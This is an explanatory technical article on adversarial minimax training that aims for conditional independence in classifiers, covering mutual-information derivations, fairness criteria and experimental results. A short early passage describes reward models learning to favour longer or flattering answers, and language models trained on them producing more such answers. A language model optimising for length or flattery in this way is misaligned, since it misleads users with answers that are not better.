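# Conditional independence as a training objective for removing spurious correlations: minimax formulations and how they fail

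## Spurious correlations, bias variables and three kinds of independence

Researchers try to build conditional independence into machine-learning classifiers so that the classifiers stop relying on misleading features. A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as photographs by the animal they show. Ordinary training rewards any feature that helps on those examples, relevant or not. If most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, the colour of the ground predicts the animal quite well, and a classifier that relies on it may fail on a cow on a beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* and call a correlation spurious when they would not count on it to persist in new data.

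Developers cannot always remove a spurious correlation by collecting better photographs. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera system that estimates the risk of aquaplaning. Its developers can film safe roads anywhere but have to stage the dangerous conditions at a special facility, so the background correlates with the label however carefully they work. Another remedy is to keep the data and change the training objective, adding a penalty when the model's internal features carry information about the misleading feature beyond what the label accounts for.

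The problem also matters for reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers and then use to train language models. If people tended to choose the longer or more flattering answer, the reward model can learn to give higher scores to longer or more flattering answers. A language model trained on those scores will then produce more of such answers, whether or not they are better.

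### Coloured digits

A small artificial case makes the problem easy to measure. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) assigned a background colour to each of the ten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They gave 90% of the images the colour of their own digit and each of the rest one of the other nine colours at random. They then trained a small neural network on 200 images of each digit. Over 100 runs, it classified on average 95.46% of new images correctly when the colours followed the same scheme, and 67.76% when the colours were random. The drop of almost 28 points shows that the network relied on colour, but it had also learned a good deal about shapes, since a network that looked only at colour would have scored 90% and about 10%.

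Y is the label, here the digit in the image. B is the bias variable, a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but should not be used to predict it; here it is the background colour. Fairness papers call B a protected or sensitive attribute and usually write it as A, while other papers call it a nuisance or spurious variable. R is the representation, the internal features that the network computes from the image and uses to make its prediction. Some papers apply the same definitions to the prediction itself, which is a very small representation.

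To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the images are split evenly between two classes and evenly between two colours, and that class and colour agree in 90% of them. Each of the two matching combinations then makes up 45% of the data, and each of the two mismatched ones makes up 5%.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of B measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about the colour before seeing anything:

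H(B) = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b)

With two equally common colours this is 1 bit, as for a fair coin. The conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the label is known:

H(B|Y) = −Σ p(y,b) log₂ p(b|y)

In the example it comes to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits. Mutual information is the difference, the number of bits by which the label reduces uncertainty about the colour:

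I(Y;B) = H(B) − H(B|Y) = 0.531

It may seem odd that a link which holds nine times out of ten is worth only about half a bit, but the occasional exceptions cost a lot of certainty. (With ten digits and ten colours, as in the experiment, the same three quantities are 3.32, 0.786 and 2.54 bits.)

Conditional mutual information applies the same subtraction after the label is known:

I(R;B|Y) = H(B|Y) − H(B|R,Y)

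This is how many extra bits of information R gives about the colour if you already know the class. Neither kind of mutual information can be negative, and each is zero exactly when the corresponding independence holds.

A network can only estimate the true probabilities. The usual training loss for its estimates q is cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q(b) over the examples, where b is the image's actual colour. Cross-entropy equals the true conditional entropy plus a gap that is zero only when the estimates are exactly right. A classifier that always puts 50% on each colour has a cross-entropy of 1 bit. One that puts 90% on the colour matching the label has a cross-entropy of 0.469 bits, the lowest possible for a classifier that is given only the label.

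### The three conditions

Plain independence, R ⊥ B, requires that the representation carry no information about the colour. Independence given the label, R ⊥ B | Y, requires this only among images of the same class. The third condition, Y ⊥ B | R, requires that the colour add nothing to the prediction of the class once R is known. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) calls these independence, separation and sufficiency. Plain independence is also called demographic parity, and independence given the label is also called equalized odds.

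Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, measure how far each condition is violated, using I(R;B), I(R;B|Y) and I(Y;B|R). The table gives these quantities, in bits, for four extreme representations of the two-colour digits.

| Representation | I(R;B) | I(R;B\|Y) | I(Y;B\|R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = Y (the class and nothing else) | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| R = B (the colour and nothing else) | 1 | 0.469 | 0 |
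| R = (Y,B) (both) | 1 | 0.469 | 0 |
| R constant (neither) | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |

The top row describes a perfect classifier that ignores colour, yet its penalty under I(R;B) is still 0.531 bits. Class and colour are correlated in the training data, so anything that reveals the class also reveals something about the colour. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes this objection for loans. If default rates differ between two groups, demographic parity rules out even a predictor that is always right, whereas independence given the label always permits it. Reimers and colleagues similarly prove that, in their model of biased data, the optimal classifier meets only the conditional criterion.

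It is less clear how much this reduces accuracy in practice. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020) trained networks on coloured images of the digits 5, 6 and 9, penalising either plain or conditional dependence as measured by a kernel statistic. With the conditional penalty, accuracy rose from the start. With the plain penalty, it eventually passed 90%, but this took up to 30 passes through the data. They suggest that the classification loss and the plain penalty conflict until the classification loss dominates. If so, the network reached its accuracy by overriding the penalty, so the result is weak support for using it, especially since the dataset is very easy.

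For the colour-only representation, I(R;B|Y) is 0.469 bits. This is the maximum, even though it is smaller than the 1 bit in the neighbouring column, because only H(B|Y) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the colour remain once the class is known. Hertweck and Räz therefore divide by H(B|Y) when they compare models, and on that scale the colour-only representation and R = (Y,B) both score 1. A network may classify perfectly from R = (Y,B) by using only Y, but it still receives the full penalty, because the penalty depends on what the features contain, not on how the last layer uses them. The constant representation satisfies the condition with a score of zero, as Hardt and colleagues point out for constant predictors. Independence given the label is therefore useless as an objective by itself and must be combined with a loss that rewards correct classification.

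Sufficiency is the condition most likely to mislead here, because a network that ignores a digit's shape and represents only its colour satisfies it perfectly. If R is the colour, then learning the colour after R adds no information.

The problem is worse with imperfect classifiers. Suppose a representation reads the class from the shape and makes 5% errors, equally often for both colours. Then I(R;B) = 0.416, I(R;B|Y) = 0 and I(Y;B|R) = 0.115. This representation never uses the colour and is more accurate than the colour-only one (95% against 90%), yet it does worse on I(Y;B|R). Where the shape is hard to read, the colour helps predict the class on the training data, and sufficiency requires R to already contain that information.

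A perfect classifier meets both conditional criteria at once, as *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) notes and the top row of the table confirms. Real classifiers generally cannot. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) proves, for any number of classes and groups, that R ⊥ B | Y and Y ⊥ B | R exclude one another if Y and B are dependent and some output can occur under every class. The reasoning is short. Suppose both conditions hold and let r be such an output. Bayes' rule then gives, for every class k and some colour b that shifts the class probabilities,

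P(Y=k | B=b) / P(Y=k) = P(R=r | B=b) / P(R=r)

The right-hand side does not depend on k, so the ratio on the left is the same for all classes. Class probabilities add up to one whether or not the colour is known, so that ratio must be 1. But then b does not shift the class probabilities, contrary to assumption. Anyone who trains an imperfect classifier on data with a spurious correlation therefore has to choose between the two criteria.

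The conflict between plain independence and independence given the label is softer. Hertweck and Räz derive the identity

I(R;B|Y) = I(R;B) − I(Y;R) + I(Y;R|B)

in which the plain quantity is one of the terms of the conditional one. On three standard datasets they found that penalising either of the two also reduced the other, while penalising sufficiency did not help with independence given the label, or the reverse.

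### Measures of success

The most direct test is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on data where the link between B and Y no longer holds. Test designers can break the link, as Clark and colleagues did with random colours, or reverse it, which is harsher. Arjovsky and colleagues reversed it using MNIST digits sorted into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random and coloured the images red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. Because of the label noise, a classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, not far above the 10% that a classifier using only colour would get, while a network that saw only greyscale images scored 73.0%.

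OOD accuracy also depends on how researchers choose which model to report. Galstyan and colleagues tested models on digits with their training colours, with new colours, and with colours swapped between digits. When they selected the model by its accuracy on the training colours, it scored 100%, 79.77% and 34.31% on these tests. When they selected by accuracy on the new colours, the scores were all about 96%. Researchers who have no data without the spurious correlation cannot select models the second way.

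Worst-group accuracy needs no separate test distribution. One groups the test images by each combination of label and bias variable, then reports the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In the two-colour example, a model that uses only colour is right 90% of the time on average but never in the two mismatched groups. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still uses worst-group accuracy as its primary measure, on benchmarks that include Waterbirds and a coloured MNIST. Unbiased accuracy, a less strict measure,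 averages the accuracies of the groups with equal weight.

Both kinds of accuracy measure the model's answers, which can improve without any change in its representation. Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, trained a network to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the bias variable, and then retrained only its last layer on resampled data. Worst-group accuracy rose by 19 points, although the features had not changed. In another comparison, training the whole network to do well on its worst group raised worst-group accuracy from 53.2% to 77.6%, but their estimate of I(R;B|Y) fell only from 0.435 to 0.409. Such gains may be good enough for a user who cares about the answers, but they are not evidence of conditional independence.

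Leakage is measured on the representation itself. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, freeze the trained network, train a fresh classifier (the attacker) to predict B from R, and say that B has leaked if the attacker beats chance on unseen examples. The result depends heavily on the attacker's data. On the two-colour digits, an attacker that sees only R = Y can predict the colour with 90% accuracy by guessing the usual colour of each class. Elazar and Goldberg therefore train and test the attacker on balanced data, where the label carries no information about B and the same attacker's accuracy would drop to 50%.

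Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, subtract a baseline instead. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, an attacker could predict the gender of the people shown from a model's outputs with 70.46% accuracy. Using the true object labels, with enough random errors added to make them as inaccurate as the model, the attacker's accuracy was 60.53%, so the model leaked about 10 points more than its task required. They warn that such figures are lower bounds, since a better attacker might find more. In terms of cross-entropy, this is because the expected loss of an attacker that sees R and Y is at least H(B|R,Y), and usually somewhat higher, so subtracting it from H(B|Y) gives at most the true I(R;B|Y). An attacker's failure may therefore mean that the representation is clean, or only that the attacker is weak.

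## The predictor against the adversary, 2014 to 2018

Elazar and Goldberg's attacker learns to predict B from a network that has finished training. Between 2014 and 2018, several groups instead trained such an attacker alongside the main network. This second network, the adversary, learns to predict B from the representation R, while the main network learns to classify its inputs and make the adversary fail. The approach is practical because the loss of a well-trained classifier gives a usable estimate of how far two distributions of features differ. As Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) point out in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, this difference is hard to measure when the features are high-dimensional, particularly when they keep changing during training.

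### Generative adversarial networks and gradient reversal

The game itself comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who used it to produce images. A generator G turns random noise into images, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that a given image is real. Both networks train on the same objective:

min over G, max over D: E_real[log D(x)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(x))]

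An objective that one set of parameters minimises and another maximises is called a minimax game. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x)). If you substitute this into the objective, D disappears and what remains is

−log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_real, p_generated)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also the mutual information between an image and a fair coin that decides whether the image shown is real or generated. So a generator trained against the best discriminator removes information about the coin, a binary variable, from its images. Replacing the image with R and the coin with B gives a penalty on spurious features.

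Goodfellow and colleagues alternated k discriminator steps with one generator step, because training the discriminator to its optimum before every generator update would be too slow and would cause overfitting on a finite dataset. In their experiments, k was 1.

Ganin and Lempitsky applied the idea to domain adaptation, where developers have labelled images from one source (the source domain) and only unlabelled images from the place where the classifier will be used (the target domain). Here B is the domain. A feature extractor computes R, a label predictor reads the class from R, and a domain classifier, which is the adversary, reads the domain from R. The objective is

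L_task − λL_adv

where L_task is the label predictor's loss, L_adv is the adversary's loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The adversary lowers L_adv, which raises the objective, while the feature extractor lowers the objective as a whole. With learning rate μ, the updates are

extractor: θ_R ← θ_R − μ(∂L_task/∂θ_R − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ_R)

label predictor: θ_Y ← θ_Y − μ ∂L_task/∂θ_Y

adversary: θ_B ← θ_B − μ ∂L_adv/∂θ_B

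These updates match those of ordinary training except for the minus sign in front of λ. With a plus sign, the extractor would make the domains easier to tell apart. To implement the minus sign in standard software, Ganin and Lempitsky placed a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the adversary. The layer passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so all three parts can train together in a single pass.

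An untrained adversary gives a noisy gradient, so they raised λ gradually from 0 to 1:

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. In the longer journal version, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, specify that the schedule applies only to the extractor's update, so that the adversary learns at full speed from the start.

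In their best-known experiment, the source domain is MNIST and the target domain consists of the same kind of digits blended into patches of colour photographs. A network trained only on the source classified 57.49% of the target images correctly, compared with 81.49% for one trained with gradient reversal and 98.91% for one trained on the target labels. The journal version reports lower accuracies (52.25%, 76.66% and 95.96%), but in both versions gradient reversal closes a little more than half of the gap between training on the source alone and training on the target labels. The method did not improve accuracy when the source was MNIST and the target was photographs of house numbers, where accuracy stayed at about 25%. In the opposite direction, it raised accuracy from 54.90% to 73.85%.

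Ganin and colleagues justify the method with an earlier theorem that bounds the error on the target domain. The bound is the sum of the error on the source domain, a divergence between the domains, a term β, and terms that shrink as the samples grow. The divergence depends on how well the best classifier in some family can tell the two domains apart, which the adversary estimates. β is the smallest combined error that any single classifier achieves on both domains. The adversary does not control β, so making features look alike across domains does not help if no single classifier works on both.

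A higher divergence does not always mean worse transfer, either. On product reviews, an existing method based on autoencoders improved transfer between product types even though its features made the types easier to tell apart. This result is consistent with an upper bound on error, but it means that hiding the domain is not always necessary.

The penalty in this setting encourages unconditional independence, R ⊥ B, because the target domain has no labels and the adversary therefore cannot compare images within a class.

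### What the game minimises

It takes three steps to work out what the main network minimises when it plays against the best possible adversary.

First hold the main network fixed, so that R is fixed too. The adversary outputs probabilities q(b|r), and its expected loss is L_adv = E[−log₂ q(b|r)]. Finding the best q for the current network is the inner problem of the game. This is a cross-entropy, so for a single value r it equals the true entropy plus the gap described earlier:

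−Σ p(b|r) log₂ q(b|r) = H(B|R=r) + Σ p(b|r) log₂ [p(b|r) / q(b|r)]

The last sum is the gap, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the best adversary reduces it to zero.

Averaging over r then gives the lowest loss that any adversary can reach:

min over q: L_adv = H(B|R)

Finally, put this back into the objective. L_adv has a minus sign there, so the maximum over adversaries is

L_task − λH(B|R) = L_task + λI(R;B) − λH(B)

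H(B) is a property of the data that training cannot change. The main network therefore minimises its task loss plus λ times the unconditional mutual information between R and B.

The two-colour digits show what this does under a spurious correlation. The representation R = Y has a task loss of 0 and an adversary loss of 0.469 bits, so its value is −0.469λ. A constant representation has a task loss of 1 bit and an adversary loss of 1 bit, so its value is 1 − λ. When λ exceeds 1/0.531, or about 1.88, the constant has the lower value, so minimising the value favours a useless representation over a perfect classifier that ignores colour.

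With a large λ, the classifier cannot be accurate, though it need not be constant. If its predictions are independent of colour, it predicts class 1 for the same share t of the images of each colour. The true shares are 10% for one colour and 90% for the other, so the error rates are at least |t − 0.1| and |0.9 − t|. Their average is at least 40%, which means that no classifier satisfying plain independence gets more than 60% of these images right.

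Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, describe the conflict in general terms. Their game has three players: an encoder that computes R, a predictor that infers Y from R, and a discriminator that infers B from R. By the same argument as above, the best predictor's loss is H(Y|R), so the encoder minimises H(Y|R) − λH(B|R) (they write γ for λ). If B has nothing to do with the label, both terms can reach their optimum together and the solution is the same for every λ, which they call a win-win equilibrium. If B and Y are correlated, the two terms conflict and λ determines the compromise. Spurious correlations always fall under the second case, because a feature uncorrelated with the label would not mislead the classifier.

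Their experiments include both cases. In one, the task was to identify people from photographs of their faces, where lighting is irrelevant to identity. They trained on 190 images of 38 people under five lighting conditions and tested on another 1,096. Their network identified 89% of the faces, compared with 85% for the best earlier method. A classifier could recover the lighting condition with 96% accuracy from the raw images and 57% from the learned representation, while guessing among five equally common conditions would give 20%.

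For the competing case, they predicted savings from census data with age as B, and credit ratings with gender as B. On the census data they reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 81.3% and 82.3% for two earlier methods of learning fair representations. They also averaged the accuracies on the minority group within each label value. With the penalty, this average rose from 74.8% to 78.8% on the census data and from 64.8% to 67.6% on the credit data. Overall accuracy was similar to or below the unpenalised baseline, so the conflict was mild here.

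Unusually, their encoder receives B as an input, which lets it correct for B's effects. For example, a network that knows a photograph is dark can brighten it. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) gives a small example in which the weights show this correction. B is 0 or 1, a hidden quantity v equals B plus noise, and the inputs are B and a noisy measurement u of v. The label depends on another noisy measurement of v. Ordinary logistic regression gave u and B a weight of 0.7 each. Deleting B from the inputs would not have removed its influence, because u is correlated with B. With an adversary, the weights became 0.6 for u and −0.6 for B, so the prediction depended on the difference u − B, which does not depend on B.

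### Pivots, and the choice of λ

*Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer, 2016) approaches the problem from particle physics, where classifiers are trained on simulations that depend on quantities nobody knows exactly. Physicists want the classifier's output f(X) to have the same distribution for every value of such a quantity, B. Statisticians call such an output a pivot. The adversary receives only f(X), which is a single number when there are two classes. B can be continuous, in which case the adversary outputs a probability density instead of a list of probabilities.

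The algorithm repeats two stages. It first holds the classifier fixed and takes K gradient steps to lower the adversary's loss, drawing a new batch of examples for each step. It then holds the adversary fixed and updates the classifier with one step to lower L_task − L_adv. A larger K keeps the adversary closer to the optimum that the entropy formula assumes, but requires more computation.

Proposition 1 gives a condition under which the result is ideal. The task loss cannot fall below H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains when you know the whole input. The best adversary's loss cannot exceed H(B), which it can achieve without looking at f(X) at all. Together these give a floor for the value of the game at λ = 1:

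L_task − H(B|f(X)) ≥ H(Y|X) − H(B)

According to the proposition, if a solution of the game reaches this floor, the classifier is both optimal and independent of B. The solution can reach the floor only if both limits hold exactly. L_task = H(Y|X) means the classifier is optimal, and H(B|f(X)) = H(B) means its output carries no information about B.

The proposition does not guarantee that any classifier reaches the floor. On the two-colour digits, H(Y|X) is 0 and H(B) is 1, so the floor is −1. The perfect classifier has a value of −0.469, which is above the floor by exactly I(Y;B), or 0.531 bits. Louppe and colleagues discuss this case. If B directly affects where the best decision boundary lies, a classifier can be optimal or independent but not both, so the weight λ becomes necessary. Raising λ from near 0 to a large value shifts the preference from accuracy to independence. They add that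 several quite different classifiers may then be equally good, and that nobody has proved that the algorithm converges for a finite K.

Louppe and colleagues' toy example has two classes of points in the plane. Class 0 is a Gaussian centred at (0, 0), and class 1 is a Gaussian centred at (1, 1 + z), where the nuisance variable z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. An ordinary network produced clearly different distributions of scores for z = −1, 0 and 1, since class 1 is easier to recognise when z is large. They then continued training against an adversary that modelled z as a mixture of five Gaussians, and the three distributions became almost identical. The decision boundary had turned towards the vertical, so the network relied more on the horizontal coordinate, which z does not affect.

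During training, the classifier's loss first rose, as the classifier became less accurate but more independent, and later fell. The adversary's loss approached its maximum of 1.419, the entropy of a standard normal in natural-log units. The combined objective stayed above its lower bound, so no classifier for this problem is both optimal and independent.

The physics example is about jets, the sprays of particles that detectors record after a collision. The task is to distinguish ordinary jets (Y = 0) from jets produced by W bosons (Y = 1), which might come from an undiscovered heavy particle. The nuisance variable is pileup, other collisions that happen at the same moment and add particles to what the detector records. Louppe and colleagues compared events without pileup to events with an average of 50 additional collisions. They measured success by the approximate median significance, a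 score for how strongly the data could count as evidence against the hypothesis that there are only ordinary jets, accounting for uncertainty about pileup.

Averaged over five runs, the score peaked at 7 without an adversary and at about 7.8 with λ = 10. At λ = 500 the peak was lower again because the classifier had lost too much accuracy. The gain at λ = 10 is moderate, but it is on the measure that matters to the physicists, so a classifier with a worse task loss can be more useful to them. The value of λ has to be found by experiment because the theory does not supply one. Xie and colleagues used 1 for the census and credit data, 2 for faces and 8 for a translation task.

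In this experiment the adversary trained only on ordinary jets, because the statistical test requires a stable output only for them. The training objective was therefore already independence given the label, but for only one of the two classes.

### Giving the adversary the label

To apply it to every class, give the adversary Y as a second input. The derivation is the same as before, except that the best prediction is now p(b|r,y) and the lowest possible loss is H(B|R,Y). The value of the game becomes

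L_task − λH(B|R,Y) = L_task + λI(R;B|Y) − λH(B|Y)

by the definition of I(R;B|Y). The last term is again a constant of the data. The main network now minimises its task loss plus λ times the conditional mutual information.

The table compares the two games on the two-colour digits at λ = 2. All figures are in bits, and lower values are better for the main network.

| Representation | Task loss | Best adversary's loss without Y | Best adversary's loss with Y | Value without Y | Value with Y |
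|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = Y | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 | −0.938 | −0.938 |
| R = B | 0.469 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| R = (Y,B) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R constant | 1 | 1 | 0.469 | −1 | 0.062 |

Only the entries for the constant R change. An adversary without Y has a loss of one bit when R is constant, so the main network benefits from hiding the class. Hiding the class no longer raises the adversary's loss once it is given Y, because it can then predict the colour from the class with 90% accuracy whatever R contains. The perfect colour-blind classifier now has the lowest possible objective value for every positive λ, since neither its task loss nor its I(R;B|Y) can fall further.

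This result depends on the class being fully readable from the shape. In the earlier case, where a reading of the shape is wrong 5% of the time, using only that reading gives a task loss of 0.286 bits and no penalty. Adding the colour to the representation lowers the task loss to 0.171 bits but adds a penalty of 0.469λ. The representation without colour has the lower objective value only if λ is above 0.245. With imperfect evidence, the two terms compete even in the conditional game, and too small a λ leaves the shortcut in place.

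Xu, Cui and colleagues later built an adversarial penalty for independence given any chosen variables, not just the label, in *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (2020). Demographic parity and equalized odds are special cases.

### The projection rule

Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary the label Y along with the predictor's output Ŷ to achieve equalized odds, which they call equality of odds. They prove that if the best such adversary cannot get its loss below H(B|Y), then Ŷ ⊥ B | Y. As above, any remaining dependence would push H(B|Ŷ,Y) below H(B|Y), and the best adversary would use it to lower its loss.

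They also changed how the predictor learns. Write g for the gradient of the task loss and a for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights W. The usual game moves W against g − λa. Zhang and colleagues move it against

g − proj_a(g) − αa

where proj_a(g) is the part of g that points along a, and α is a positive weight.

A numerical example shows the purpose of the middle term, the projection. Let g = (3, 1), a = (1, 0) and the weight be 1. The usual game moves W in the direction −(2, 1). The task gradient outweighs the penalty, so this step helps the adversary, lowering its loss by 2 to first order. With the projection, the direction is −(−1, 1) = (1, −1), which to first order raises the adversary's loss by 1 but also raises the task loss by 2.

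The projection also changes the meaning of the weight. In the usual game, training can settle at a point where g = λa, and λ is then the rate at which the predictor trades one loss for the other. After the projection, what remains of g is perpendicular to a and can never cancel αa, so the update vanishes only where both gradients are zero. There is then no trade-off rate, and α only sets how fast the predictor moves to increase the adversary's loss.

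Their convergence proposition has strong assumptions. Let U be the adversary's weights. The adversary's loss L_adv(W,U) must be convex in U, concave in W and continuously differentiable. There must be predictor weights W₀ for which the output is the same for every input, and adversary weights U₀ that ignore the output and are the best response to W₀. Finally, both players must converge, to W* and U*. The conclusion is that L_adv(W*,U*) = L_adv(W*,U₀), so the adversary gains nothing from seeing the output. The proof is a chain of inequalities that begins and ends with the same quantity:

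L_adv(W*,U₀) ≥ L_adv(W*,U*) ≥ L_adv(W₀,U*) ≥ L_adv(W₀,U₀) = L_adv(W*,U₀)

The first inequality holds because otherwise the adversary, whose loss is convex in U, would still be moving towards U₀. The second holds because otherwise the predictor would still be moving towards W₀. The third holds because U₀ is the best response to W₀. The final equality holds because U₀ does not use the predictor's output, so the adversary's loss does not depend on W.

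The proposition assumes convergence, so it describes the end point of training without showing that training reaches it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most neural networks do not meet the other assumptions. If the adversary's loss is not concave in W, the predictor may stop at a point where small changes to W no longer increase that loss, although a larger change would.

### The census experiment

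Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult dataset from the US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and B is their recorded sex. The predictor is a logistic regression. The adversary is almost as simple, but it can sharpen the predicted probability into a yes-or-no decision before using it.

| Error rate | Women, ordinary training | Women, with adversary | Men, ordinary training | Men, with adversary |
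|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2.48% | 6.47% | 9.17% | 7.01% |
| False negatives | 44.92% | 44.58% | 36.67% | 43.49% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, or 249 more errors among 16,281 people. The adversary brought the groups' error rates closer together partly by making the predictor worse. The predictor wrongly classified 193 more women as high earners and missed 222 more men who were high earners, while it made 164 fewer false positives among men.

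The remaining differences between women and men are not statistically significant (p = 0.25 for false positives and 0.62 for false negatives). The test for false negatives is weak, because the test set contains only 590 women who earned more than $50,000, and a gap of up to about four percentage points would have gone undetected. Calculated from the published counts, the conditional mutual information between the yes-or-no decision and sex fell from about 0.011 bits to less than 0.0001 with the adversary. The initial value was small even though the men's false positive rate had been almost four times the women's.

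Before tuning, the predictor tended to get stuck near demographic parity instead of equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues solved this by increasing α in proportion to the square root of the step number and making the predictor's learning rate inversely proportional to the step number. They call adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy", and warn that poor settings make it diverge quickly. Clark and colleagues still chose this method as the adversarial baseline for their 2020 work.

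### A guarantee for every classifier built on R

An adversary that sees only a classifier's output constrains only that classifier. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) considers a data owner who passes the representation R to companies that will train their own classifiers. Some of these companies may not care about fairness, and some may want to discriminate. The owner therefore needs a guarantee that covers any classifier g that anyone could build on R.

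For two classes and two groups, they measure unfairness by the differences in error rates:

Δ(g) = |P(g=1|B=0,Y=0) − P(g=1|B=1,Y=0)| + |P(g=1|B=0,Y=1) − P(g=1|B=1,Y=1)|

It is 0 under equalized odds and at most 2. The adversary h sees R and Y and guesses B. Its objective, which it maximises, adds up its success rates in the four combinations of group and class and subtracts 2, the sum it would get by guessing at random:

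S(h) = P(h=0|B=0,Y=0) + P(h=1|B=1,Y=0) + P(h=0|B=0,Y=1) + P(h=1|B=1,Y=1) − 2

Their theorem is that the best adversary's objective is at least Δ(g) for every classifier g that takes R as its input.

The proof turns the classifier into an adversary. For any g, the adversary uses g's output as its guess of B, but reverses the guess in any class where g outputs 1 more often for group 0 than for group 1. It can do this because it receives Y as input. Its success rates for the two groups in each class then add up to 1 plus the absolute difference in how often g outputs 1 for each group, so its objective is exactly Δ(g). The best adversary does at least as well.

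On the two-colour digits, the best adversary scores 0 against R = Y, and no classifier built on that representation can treat the colours differently within a class. Against R = (Y,B), the best adversary scores the maximum of 2. The original classifier may ignore colour, but someone else could build a classifier on the same features that outputs only the colour. If the adversary received only a classifier's yes-or-no output and the label, its best score would equal Δ for that classifier but guarantee nothing about any other.

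Madras and colleagues chose this objective over cross-entropy because it weights each combination of group and class equally, whereas a large group can dominate cross-entropy. To train with gradients, they replaced the yes-or-no guesses with probabilities and averaged the absolute errors within each combination. On the Adult data, training with the objective for a given fairness criterion usually gave the best accuracy when they required violations of that criterion to be small. Elsewhere the results were uneven, which they attributed to unstable training.

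They tested whether a representation could transfer to new tasks using the health records of more than 60,000 patients, with B indicating whether a patient was over 70. They trained the representation so that a decoder could reconstruct the records, while an adversary penalised information about age conditional on a label for the risk of death. They then froze the representation and trained ordinary classifiers on it for ten new tasks, each predicting insurance claims for one medical condition. Averaged over the ten tasks, Δ was 0.158, compared with 0.261 for networks trained directly on the records without any penalty and 0.249 when the adversary had seen only the output and the label. The representation gave the fairest classifier on seven of the ten tasks, with slightly lower accuracy.

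The comparison between 0.158 and 0.249 is good evidence for giving the adversary R instead of the output. However, the theorem does not cover these tasks, because it bounds the gap only for the label the adversary was given, and these tasks have other labels. It also requires the best possible adversary. Madras and colleagues trained a new network to predict the age group from their representation, and it was right 76.1% of the time. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 74% of the time, and predicting from a representation learned without a fairness penalty was right 78.7% of the time. The penalty removed a little more than half of the new network's advantage over always guessing the larger group.

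## Why a defeated adversary does not prove independence, 2018 to 2022

The guarantees for the adversarial game all assume the best possible adversary. In practice the adversary is a network part of the way through its own training, and its loss mixes two quantities. If it receives R and Y, the entropy derivation gives

L_adv = H(B|Y) − I(R;B|Y) + gap

where the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary's probabilities and the true ones. It is tempting to read a loss of H(B|Y), or accuracy at chance level, as a sign that I(R;B|Y) has reached zero. But the loss takes the same value whenever the gap equals the information that is left. The main network can raise the loss either by removing information about B or by widening the gap, and the objective rewards both equally.

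### Fresh attackers recover what the adversary missed

Elazar and Goldberg tested this on Twitter messages. Their main network predicted either a message's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user. They took the sentiment labels from emojis, which they then deleted from the messages. B was the author's race, gender or age group, with dialect and location used as proxies for race. They balanced the data so that the label was independent of B and chance accuracy was 50%.

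During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained an attacker with the adversary's architecture on the same messages.

| Task and B | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
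| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
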